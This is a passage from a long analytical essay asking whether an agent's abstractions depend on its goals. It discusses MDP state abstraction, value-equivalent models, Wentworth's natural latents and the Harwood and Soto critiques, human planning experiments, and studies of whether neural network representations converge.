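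Lossy compression therefore needs a standard of relevance, either d or Y, but that standard doesn't have to be a goal. Y could be next month's weather in another country, and in Wentworth's definition of an abstraction, Y is in effect whatever is far away.

### A game with 36 pixels

Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game for two agents that differ only in their goals. The board is a 6 × 6 grid of pixels that starts in a random pattern of black and white. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. It gets its score after a million steps. Goal A gives a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Goal B gives a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4 × 4 square.

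A program with plenty of memory could have a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels. Harwood supposes that both agents need short programs, and expects the agent with goal A to group pixels into top and bottom and the agent with goal B to group them into rim and centre. To see what is at stake, suppose the program can see the colour of the pixel under the cursor but can use only one or two bits about where that pixel is. These are the best possible scores:

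| What the program knows about position | Goal A | Goal B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18 | 20 |
| Top or bottom | 36 | 20 |
| Rim or centre | 18 | 36 |
| Both | 36 | 36 |

Each half of the board contains 10 rim pixels and 8 inner ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help determine whether it is on the rim. An agent with goal B and the top-or-bottom bit can do no better than paint everything white, which it could have done without the bit.

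Keeping as much information as possible doesn't determine which bit to keep either. There are about 4.5 billion ways to divide 36 pixels into two equal groups, and each gives exactly one bit about the cursor's position. Only one of them allows a perfect score under goal A. So purpose does determine the best summary in this setting, where the goal and the memory limit are both fixed.

Agents with different goals can need the same summary. An agent that wants the top half white and the bottom half black wants every pixel to be the opposite colour from goal A, but it needs the same bit. With two bits, a program can tell apart four regions of the board, which is enough for all 16 goals that assign one colour to each region. An agent that doesn't yet know which of these goals it will have to pursue has a reason to keep both bits.

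Two target pictures drawn at random from the 2³⁶ possible ones would almost certainly need different bits, but few real goals are like random pictures. The board is also unusual because it starts in a random pattern, so no pixel provides evidence about any other, and there are no regularities that might help with many goals at once. Harwood uses the game in a wider argument against the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the game alone shows only that goals *can* affect what a summary should keep.

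A commenter on Harwood's post suggested putting both agents on the same board. The agent with goal A would have a reason to learn about the rim and the centre, because it could use them to predict what its opponent will do. The two goals conflict over the 18 pixels in the top part of the rim and the bottom part of the centre. An agent needs both bits to know which pixels the other will keep flipping back.

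### What a summary must keep for planning

The pixel game rewards only the final pattern. In many tasks each choice also affects later ones, so a summary has to help the agent plan. Researchers often describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy, usually with later rewards counting for less.

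In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006), Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman order five kinds of abstraction from finest to coarsest. Each kind merges states only if they match on whatever that kind preserves.

| What the abstraction preserves | What it can discard |
| --- | --- |
| Rewards, and the chances of moving between groups of states | Details that never affect any reward |
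| The value of every action under every policy | How those values come about |
| The value of every action under the best policy | What would happen if the agent acted badly later |
| The best action and its value | How bad the other actions are |
| The best action | How good the situation is |

Even the finest of these abstractions depends on a goal, because it preserves rewards. If none of the agent's actions ever brought a reward, all states would be the same in everything this abstraction preserves, so it could merge them all into one.

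In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman describe an agent that moves around a small grid and can also adjust a counter and a colour, each with d possible values. Neither adjustment is worth making. The penalty for changing the counter is always 1, but the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action must therefore keep the colour. One that preserves only the best action and its value can ignore both the counter and the colour. With d = 100, each grid position has 10,000 detailed states, which the first abstraction reduces to 100 and the second to 1.

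A summary that only has to preserve the best action can be even coarser, keeping the agent's horizontal position and ignoring its vertical one. But standard planning methods can find the wrong policy with such a summary, as a simpler case shows. Suppose a fruit picker comes to a fork. The left path leads to a full orchard where picking earns 10, and the right path leads to a nearly bare one where picking earns 2. She also earns 1 for delivering a letter on the right path. Picking is the best action in both orchards, so the coarsest summary merges them into one state with a single value, v. The left path then seems to be worth v and the right path v + 1, so she goes right and earns 3 instead of 10.

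If someone told her to go left at the fork and pick fruit in any orchard, she could do so using the same coarse summary. The summary has enough detail for her to carry out the best plan, but not enough for her to find it.

Walsh and colleagues report a similar pattern for Q-learning, a method that estimates the values of actions by trial and error. With any of the three finest abstractions, it converges to the best policy. If the abstraction preserves only the best action and its value, the estimates may not settle as long as the agent's behaviour keeps changing, but the policy based on them is still the best one. With the coarsest abstraction, Q-learning can settle on a worse policy. Methods that search directly for a good policy, without estimating values, may still succeed.

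All five abstractions require exact agreement, which is rare in a detailed world. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that exact abstraction achieves little where no two situations are alike, and they study abstractions that merge nearly equivalent states. How much the merged states can differ depends on how much loss of reward is acceptable.

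### Models that are accurate only where it matters

An agent can also simplify its model of how the world changes. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should be accurate about whatever the agent will use it to calculate. A common step in planning takes a function v, which estimates how good each state is, and updates it for a policy π:

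T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ·v(S′)].

A is the action that π picks in state s, r is the reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. For example, if a walker dislikes rain and snow equally and nothing else depends on which one falls, a model that predicts rain whenever it should predict snow is value equivalent to an accurate model.

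Grimm and colleagues compared models trained this way with models trained to predict the next state, on simple tasks such as crossing four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. When both had the same limited capacity, the value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when that capacity was small. A model trained to predict everything can waste capacity on details that don't affect the agent's choices.

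But the more uses a model has to serve, the less it can leave out. Grimm and colleagues prove that as one adds policies and functions, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks until only the true model is left. For example, in a world with ten states and four actions, a description of how actions lead from state to state has 360 numbers that can vary freely. If a model has to give the right updates for five independent functions, under policies that between them cover every action in every state, at most 200 numbers remain free, and with ten such functions none do.

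This is a reason to expect agents with many different purposes to need similar models, but it applies less to an agent with one fixed reward, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows. That paper requires a model to give the correct long-run value of each policy, rather than the correct update for arbitrary functions. Several different models can meet this requirement even when it covers every possible policy, and all of them are good enough for finding the best policy. An agent can therefore consider every way of pursuing one goal without learning everything about its world.

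The best-known system of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and video games by planning with a learned model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and policies, but not to make the states in its model match the real ones. The survey adds that a model can be adequate for a restricted set of policies and still simulate the environment poorly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that MuZero's model may work very well for the agent's current policy but be less reliable for judging a very different one.

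Training can also fail to get values right. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that training methods in MuZero's family can favour the wrong model if the model's own predictions involve chance. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, so it is worth 5 on average, and the model can also predict a state worth 4. In a simple version of the training, the penalty is the squared difference between the value of the real outcome and the value of an outcome sampled from the model. A perfect model has an average penalty of 50, because its sampled outcome differs from the real one half the time. A model that always predicts the state worth 4 has an average penalty of 26, although it gets the average value wrong.

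To fix this, Voelcker and colleagues propose drawing at least two predictions from the model, using them to estimate how much its predictions vary, and subtracting that estimate from the penalty. A model that makes a single definite prediction doesn't have this problem if it can represent a state worth exactly 5. It can then get the value right by predicting that state, even if no such state exists.

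### States defined by goals

The abstractions considered so far simplify a set of states that exists independently of the agent. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that an agent's goals define its states in the first place. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of around the seventh century, who held that we group different things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. Someone who wants to drink may count various objects as cups because they can drink water from all of them, even if the objects have nothing else in common.

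An experience, in their formal definition, is a finite sequence of observations and actions. H is the set of all experiences, and Δ(H) is the set of probability distributions over them. A goal g is a preference relation on these distributions, where A ≽_g B means that the agent finds A at least as desirable as B. If A ≽_g B and B ≽_g A both hold, the agent is indifferent between them, written A ~_g B. The agent's states are then the groups into which indifference divides the distributions:

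S_g = Δ(H) / ~_g.

Amir and colleagues call these groups telic states, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. In their example, six routes lead from someone's home to a park. If she only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass her favourite café form one telic state and the others form another.

Kennedy's goal divided outcomes in much the same way. Amir and colleagues add the claim that agents use such groups as states for learning and acting, so that describing the world and evaluating it are a single process. I don't think the definition establishes this. To sort the routes, the walker has to know which ones pass the café, and she can't learn that from wanting coffee. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a model of its environment and set aside how it acquires one, so their account still has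 a descriptive part outside the telic states.

Telic states can also leave out what the agent needs in order to act. Two routes may be equally good even if the walker must turn left halfway along one and right halfway along the other. If her choices depend only on her telic state, she can't tell which way to turn. Amir and colleagues accept that policies based on telic states may not be optimal. The fruit picker's summary had the opposite problem, because it kept the best action but discarded the value of each orchard.

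The version they suggest for noisy environments has a smaller problem. It treats two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than a small amount ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and three plans succeed with probabilities 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The middle plan is equivalent to each of the others, but the first and third aren't equivalent to each other, so the rule doesn't divide the plans into separate groups. An agent could round the probabilities instead, but it would have to choose where to put the boundaries, and the goal doesn't determine that.

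### What people keep in mind when they plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people represent only the parts of a problem that matter for their plan. Participants saw a maze from above and moved a blue dot to a goal. In the main experiment, each maze had a black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles. The hypothesis was that people choose a construal c, a subset of the obstacles to take into account, with a high value of

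VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here π_c is the best plan for a maze that contains only the obstacles in c, U(π_c) is how well this plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. Each step lowers U(π_c) by 1, so keeping an obstacle in mind is worthwhile only if it saves more than one step.

In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles into those the model predicted people would represent and those it didn't. Obstacles in the first group were more likely to have high awareness ratings (χ² = 23.03, p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶), and the effect size, w = 0.52, is large by the usual convention. For each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction, awareness was 0.133 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was slightly smaller (0.115) when the obstacles disappeared before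 people began to move, so that they had to plan the whole route in advance.

To check whether people simply notice obstacles near their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes with some obstacles that were far from the best route but still important for finding it. They showed 78 people two possible locations for an obstacle and asked which was correct. The model predicted both their accuracy (a coefficient of 0.648) and their confidence (0.104). In control experiments, 88 people looked at the same patterns without planning, and 80 followed a marked trail through the mazes. After adjusting for the controls' answers, the coefficient for accuracy was still 0.58, but the one for confidence fell to 0.039. In a separate group that rated awareness, the coefficient fell from 0.175 to 0.054. Much of what people reported about their awareness and confidence thus seems to come from seeing the maze or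 moving through it, but their accuracy is harder to explain without planning.

Another version hid each obstacle until the participant moved the mouse over it, and the model predicted which ones people looked at. Ho and colleagues compared the model with ten other explanations, such as distance from the path and other planning methods. For each of nine measures, the model was one of the two best single predictors.

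These results are good evidence that people fit their representations to the task. They are less direct evidence about the effect of goals, because each new maze changed the goal, the starting point and the obstacles together. A more direct test would move only the goal and check whether people remember different obstacles.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses the same model in reverse, to estimate biases in people's attention from their behaviour. This could help anyone trying to infer goals from behaviour. A driver who scrapes a parked car may have left it out of her representation of the road. An observer who assumes she noticed it might conclude that she didn't mind hitting it.

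It is unclear how people could find the best construal. Seven obstacles have 128 subsets, and Ho and colleagues' program planned a route for each subset and tested it in the full maze. This takes far more work than planning with all seven obstacles, and Ho and colleagues don't claim that people do it. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose that people imagine moving along a route, look a little way ahead, and add an obstacle to their representation only when they are about to run into it. People would also tend to forget obstacles that haven't mattered for a while.

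Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine earlier experiments and highlighted three. In the memory experiment, the two models were almost equally good, and their correlations with people's answers were 0.95 and 0.93. The difference was much larger when people had to uncover the obstacles, where the just-in-time model had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 and the older model had 0.65 and 0.74.

In 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time method also best balanced short routes, little computation and few remembered obstacles for most of the penalties on computation and memory that Chen and colleagues tried. When the penalty for memory was low, searching for the ideal subset worked better if computation had no penalty, and keeping every obstacle in mind worked better if computation had a high one. So the best summary depends on the penalties for computation and memory, as well as on the goal.

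The two models make different predictions about a maze with two routes that look equally promising, one of which is blocked further along. Ho and colleagues' model predicts that everyone will represent the obstacle blocking that route. Chen and colleagues' model predicts that only people who happen to try that route first will represent it. Under Chen and colleagues' model, two people with the same goal could therefore reach it by the same path but remember different obstacles.

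## Abstractions fixed by the world, and whether different goals lead to the same ones

Two people can remember different obstacles from the same maze, but neither of them decided where the obstacles went. Wentworth's case for natural abstractions starts from facts like this. He argues that an agent's purpose influences which summaries it learns, but the world determines which good summaries there are.

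### One summary for many questions

In *What is Abstraction?*, Wentworth constructs an abstraction from a detailed model and a set of queries, which are statements whose probabilities someone wants to know. The abstract model keeps all the information that affects those probabilities and discards the rest. For example, a man who tells a friend that he is going to play tennis leaves out the court, the racket and his opponent, but the friend can still infer that he will probably hit a fuzzy ball within the hour and is less likely to answer his phone.

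In this definition the choice of queries still determines what the summary keeps. Wentworth calls an abstraction natural when a large set of queries can all be answered with roughly the same information. People can choose their queries, but how many of them the same information will answer depends on the system being described. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and recording the position and velocity of each one takes six numbers. Yet if the air is near equilibrium, its temperature, its volume and the number of molecules are enough to predict its pressure and most other large-scale measurements.

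When a commenter objected that lossy compression depends on what one wants, Wentworth replied that lossless compression doesn't. Any part of the world has a shortest complete description, and lossy summaries made for particular goals will often reuse pieces of it. For example, a program that drops part of a text can still use the short codes for common letters, as long as the letter frequencies stay about the same. This is a good reason to expect some overlap between agents' abstractions, but some goals may need abstractions that don't reuse these pieces.

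### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaces the set of queries with two conditions that don't mention queries. A latent variable is a variable that isn't observed directly but is used in a model to explain observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two well-separated chunks of a gas, and let Λ be a latent variable.

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)·P(X₂ | Λ).
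- **Redundancy:** either part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly does. Anyone can estimate it accurately from either chunk, and once they know it, they can learn practically nothing more about the motions of the molecules in one chunk by observing those in the other. A complete record of the first chunk would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second chunk. The fact that the substance is a gas satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because the two chunks would still have their temperature in common.

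Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines every variable satisfying redundancy. The exact version has a short proof. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself. The probability p that it takes any particular value must then satisfy p = p², so p is 0 or 1. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value once Λ is known.

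A natural latent therefore contains the least information of any mediator and the most information of any redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they can differ only in how they express the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

The theorem also shows when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. No other variable has this guarantee, because Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable. X₁ counts as a mediator because, once it is known, it is fixed and can't vary with X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob might also use X₂, so hers must be a function of X₂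 alone as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The guarantee is only that Bob has enough information to work out the temperature, not that he has done so. He could, for example, have memorised the state of every molecule in one chunk without ever calculating the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that meet the guarantee's conditions.

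### How much error to accept

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is in effect whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias exactly mediates between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant because both batches usually give the same one. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. An approximate version of the theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, and the actual figure is about 0.04.

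The median isn't a natural latent, though, because the batches share nearly 4 bits of information about each other and the median captures less than one of them. The bias itself would be a better candidate, but 1,000 flips don't reveal it exactly. Suppose we divide the possible biases into equal bands and use only the band as the latent variable. Both conditions then hold only approximately, with roughly these errors:

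| Number of bands | Uncertainty about the band after one batch | Information the batches still share once the band is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.04 bits | 2.9 bits |
| 10 | 0.3 bits | 1.0 bit |
| 100 | 2.3 bits | 0.01 bits |

Narrower bands improve mediation but worsen redundancy. Carol's coin has no exact natural latent, so no choice of bands removes both errors. An exact latent requires a quantity that comes out the same from both batches every time. But any number of heads in the first batch can occur with any number in the second, even if the combination is improbable, so the only such quantity is a constant.

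Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist, and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. The proven limit on the approximation error depends on how one groups the observations. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, the limit is poor if each roll counts as a separate part, and much better if the rolls are grouped into two parts of 500.

### Whether these choices amount to a purpose

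The result about translation assumes that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about the two parts, although they may disagree about everything else. It also assumes that they divide their observations into the same parts, and somebody has to decide how much error is acceptable.

Dividing the same system into different parts can completely change the natural latent. Suppose two rooms each contain a lamp and a battery-powered clock. The lamps are on one circuit that someone switches on and off at random, and both clocks show the correct time. If X₁ is everything in one room and X₂ is everything in the other, the natural latent consists of the time and whether the lamps are on. If X₁ is the two lamps and X₂ is the two clocks, the parts share no information, so the only natural latent is a constant.

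Dividing things by room doesn't require a goal. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, which is a sensible default because physical influences mostly pass through neighbouring places. But their theorem doesn't require this separation, so the default comes from physics or from the agents' senses.

The acceptable error is closer to a purpose. Someone who only wants to know which way Carol's coin leans can use two bands, but a casino that sets its odds by the coin needs many more because small errors cost it money. A distortion function expresses this kind of fact.

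Like the relevant variable Y in the information bottleneck, these choices set a standard of relevance that doesn't have to come from anyone's goals. So natural latents are a good counterexample to the claim that only a goal can single out a summary. But they don't show that the world alone singles one out, because dividing the same two rooms differently gave different answers.

### One particle in a gas

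Martín Soto challenged Wentworth on the example of a gas, which looks like the best case for natural abstractions. He suggested that pressure is useful to us only because we care about large-scale patterns, and that an agent that cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it. Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume summarise almost everything about a gas's current state that helps predict its later state. The particle's later position is part of that later state, so the three numbers also summarise what there is to know about it.

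Soto objected that the pressure gives no information about where the particle is. Wentworth answered that agents can't choose which facts they track, because their observations limit what they can distinguish. A gas is chaotic, so predicting one particle's path requires extremely precise measurements. A molecule of air collides several billion times a second, and each collision multiplies an error in its path perhaps a hundredfold. At that rate, an error of one part in 10²⁰ becomes as large as the path itself after ten collisions, which take about two billionths of a second.

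Wentworth and Soto each seem to be partly right. Wentworth shows that the three numbers are enough for this agent, but not that it needs all of them. Only the volume helps, because it limits where the particle could be. Wentworth allows for this, since an agent can always discard more information. He adds that an agent interested in, say, the tenth binary digit of the particle's position can't predict it at all and needs no abstraction. So caring about one particle can make pressure useless, as Soto says, but it doesn't replace it with a different abstraction.

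Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on an agent's senses and possibly on its goals, and Wentworth agreed. But Wentworth expects senses and goals to make less difference as agents become more capable. People can't see infrared light, but they built thermal cameras and now have concepts for what the cameras detect. Some goals also reward general competence. If players of a board game learn how to win only near the end, they do well to gather resources and information that would help under many possible rules. Soto found Wentworth's expectation reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it.

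A critic of Wentworth's side of the exchange pointed out that an agent able to learn any natural abstraction may not learn it easily. Some concepts require learning many others first, and an agent with limited time will learn only those that help with its goals. Another worry concerned final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. Few people who aren't religious Jews would develop the concept of a kosher animal on their own, although anyone who wants to predict what religious Jews eat has a reason to learn it.

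Soto objected more generally to the idea that natural abstractions are the ones that matter for many things. He argued that we first have to say which things count, because if we count every possible way of grouping the states of the world, no abstraction matters for more things than any other.

A small example supports him. Suppose a gas has eight equally likely states, four hot and four cold, and someone randomly paints four of them red and the other four blue. There are 4,140 ways to sort eight states into groups, and each gives a different question about which group the gas is in. Swapping labels among the states turns the hot-or-cold grouping into the red-or-blue one, and only reorders the list of questions. So for every question that temperature helps to answer, colour helps to answer another equally well.

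Temperature can be a better abstraction than the alternatives only if some questions count for more than others. If the weights reflect what people care about, the choice of abstraction again depends on goals. The weights could instead reflect what physically possible agents can measure or influence, which would not favour any particular agent's goals. That seems the most promising reply, but it requires averaging over possible agents, and Soto suspected that it would be hard to say how to do this.

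Natural latents avoid counting questions, but they still need something to prevent the exchange of labels. The division into parts prevents it. Arbitrarily exchanging the labels of a gas's states turns what used to be the state of the left-hand chunk into a mixture of facts about both chunks.

### Harwood's four conditions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes a further claim, that a wide variety of agents will in fact end up with the same abstractions. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood asks what would count as evidence against this. He argues that two systems can be expected to converge only if they are alike in four ways:

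- **Senses.** A system with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", while one with a black-and-white camera doesn't.
- **Environments.** Someone who has never left North Sentinel Island, whose people have almost no contact with outsiders, has probably not formed the concept of a laptop.
- **Constraints.** A tarantula wouldn't acquire the concept of Bulgaria even if it attended lectures on Bulgarian history.
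- **Utility functions.** This was the point of the game with 36 pixels. Honeybees also have an abstraction for the dance that tells them where nectar is, and people understood it only after years of study by those who wanted to.

Harwood thinks defenders of the hypothesis could explain away almost any failure to converge by pointing to one of these differences. If they accept all four conditions, he says, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions. He also offers to take any abstraction and design a system that lacks it.

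In the comments, Wentworth accepted only the condition about environments. He said that systems with different senses can converge, but that the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. He rejected the conditions about constraints and utility functions outright. He said one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that systems with different constraints or utility functions don't converge, provided that their goals reward general-purpose capabilities and the systems have acquired them.

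Wentworth holds that any environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, rather than a continuum. He predicts that less capable, narrow agents use only some of them, and that agents with similar senses or goals tend to use similar subsets. Harwood's two pixel players would be narrow agents in this sense.

He claims that reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient uses natural abstractions. An agent could instead simulate everything in full detail, which would be correct but might take exponentially more computation. It could also use an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, and make worse predictions.

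This reply answers the charge of triviality by specifying what would falsify the hypothesis. But without an independent test of generality, a defender could dismiss any agent that fails to converge as too narrow to count. The prediction about discreteness avoids this problem because it applies to narrow agents too, but testing it requires a rule for when two abstractions are the same. One commenter noted that cultures have measured in metres, cubits and stadia, but took the natural abstraction to be distance rather than any of its units. On that approach, the different bands for Carol's coin would all count as versions of one abstraction, the coin's bias.

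Harwood also reports a colleague's suggestion for making "similar" measurable. Small changes to a utility function may change an agent's abstractions only slightly, and a large change in its abstractions may require an exponentially different utility function. Harwood had not found any work that tested this.

### Do trained networks come to agree?

Researchers can test some of these claims by comparing how different artificial neural networks represent the same inputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that these representations were becoming more alike across network designs, training objectives, and even kinds of data. They treated images and text as projections of one underlying reality, and conjectured that larger networks trained on more varied data and tasks would converge on a shared representation of it. One reason they gave is that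 the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work well enough for all of them.

Later work disputed the measurements. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two networks represent the same items. It calculates how similar each pair of items is within each network, then scores how well the two sets of similarities match, from 0 to 1. Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the items closest to a given item in each network and counts how many the two networks have in common.

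Chance agreement affects these measures very differently. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that the CKA of unrelated networks rises with their width, which is how many numbers they use to represent each item. If both networks produced pure noise, with eight times as many numbers per item as there were items, their linear CKA would be about 0.89. If we instead compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 items, unrelated networks would share about 1% of them. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deep networks more chances of a high score.

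To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which image went with which text and counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled data rarely reached. They retested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. The table shows how strongly similarity correlated with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
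| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another comparison of overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Researchers have concluded that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

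Two papers from autumn 2026 weaken that conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and global agreement is hard to interpret. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the upward trend in CKA can disappear because the correction works on the best match over all layers. It therefore remains open whether networks converge globally.

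The natural abstraction hypothesis may need only agreement about neighbours. Two people can share the concept of a tree if both group oaks with pines rather than with lamp posts, even if they disagree about how similar an oak is to a pine. But the measures don't show whether networks pick from a discrete set of abstractions, which is Wentworth's more distinctive claim.

There is also no consensus on what the networks are converging to, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. Many large language models also learn from the same websites, books and encyclopaedias. People wrote these for human purposes, so even real agreement between models could partly reflect what people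 find worth mentioning.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and shared data. It found a CKA similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models with random weights, and 0.612 between trained ones. The untrained score might be high partly because CKA is sensitive to width. The paper also reports almost no similarity in the layer where text first enters trained models and says that convergence emerges in later layers through learning, a pattern that is hard to explain by design alone.

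### Changing the task but not the world

Testing Harwood's condition about utility functions requires networks that see the same world but have different tasks. Comparing existing networks can't fully separate the effects of task and data. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured the similarity of every pair among 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. Pairs that were relatively similar on one set tended to be relatively similar on another, with an average correlation of 0.756. This consistency depended more on the models' training objectives than on their design or size. But objectives and training data partly varied together. For example, only models trained to match images with text had learned from the largest collections.

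Ciernik and colleagues also found that models can be accurate without representing images similarly. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, many pairs of accurate models represented the images quite differently. On narrower collections, such as pictures of flowers, accurate models tended to have similar representations. The researchers suggest that there is more than one way to classify varied photographs correctly, for instance by using the background as a clue. If so, a rich environment can support several good sets of abstractions, at least for classifying pictures.

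In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks on the same images and varied only the labels. Each image contained a shape and a digit and had a colour. With the least overlap between tasks, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In the middle conditions, each network learned two of the three attributes, sharing one. In the last condition, both learned all three. The similarity of their representations, measured by CKA, rose as the tasks overlapped more, so the training goal affected the representations even though the images stayed the same.

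Li and colleagues estimated the mutual information between overlap and similarity at 0.360 when they varied the shared data, 0.566 when they varied the shared task, and 0.747 when they varied both. They warn that the task-only results are less comparable because they used a different collection of images. The number of classes also changed along with the overlap, from 8 or 10 in the first condition to 800 in the last. Some of the increase in similarity could therefore come from each network having to represent more information about each image, whether or not the other network represented the same information.

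This alternative explanation would fit Wentworth's expectation that agents with broader tasks converge. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested it more directly. The "world" was the locations of 5,075 real cities. Networks saw only code names for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross, and never the coordinates. Each of the seven kinds of question was a separate task.

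Networks that each learned a single task represented the cities differently. Learning distances produced thread-like arrangements, learning angles a smooth surface, and learning compass directions fragmented clusters. Still, Park could recover the cities' coordinates from most of these networks with a simple linear formula. So the networks often had information about the same underlying variable but organised it differently.

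Networks that learned two or three tasks each were much more alike than networks trained on one, even when they had no tasks in common. Their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. This seems to be due to the variety of tasks rather than better performance, because the single-task networks were also highly accurate, except for the one trained only on line crossing, which never learned the task.

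This is the best evidence here for Wentworth's side. Networks trained on one task each developed different representations of the same world, which supports Harwood, but networks trained on several tasks each converged, even when their tasks were completely different. However, the networks were small and had the same design, and Park chose seven tasks that all depend on where the cities are. An agent that wanted to know which city names are anagrams of each other would not need the map. A few geometry questions also don't amount to the general-purpose capability that Wentworth's test requires.

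Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean to see whether a network that had learned all seven tasks could fit them into its existing map. Further training on angles, using the new cities, helped it answer other kinds of question about them, but training on distances didn't. When two tasks were used to introduce the new cities, errors in locating them from the network's representations were often nearly ten times as large if one of those tasks was distance. A network that had learned about the new cities from the start represented them as accurately as any other city, so their position in the ocean didn't cause the errors. All seven tasks could use the same map, but whether the network placed a new city correctly on it depended on which task had introduced the city.

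## Whether something needs a purpose to represent anything

Park could calculate where a city was from the numbers inside a trained network, so those numbers carried information about its location. Saying that they *represented* its location is a stronger claim, because a representation can be wrong. When Park's calculation put an invented city in the wrong part of the ocean, the network may have been mistaken about the city, or the numbers may just have been a poor guide for Park, and the statistics are the same in both cases.

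### Why correlation is not enough

Correlation can't define representation, because mutual information is symmetric: I(X; Y) = I(Y; X). A street map of New York contains exactly as much information about the streets as the streets contain about the map, yet the map represents the streets and not the other way around.

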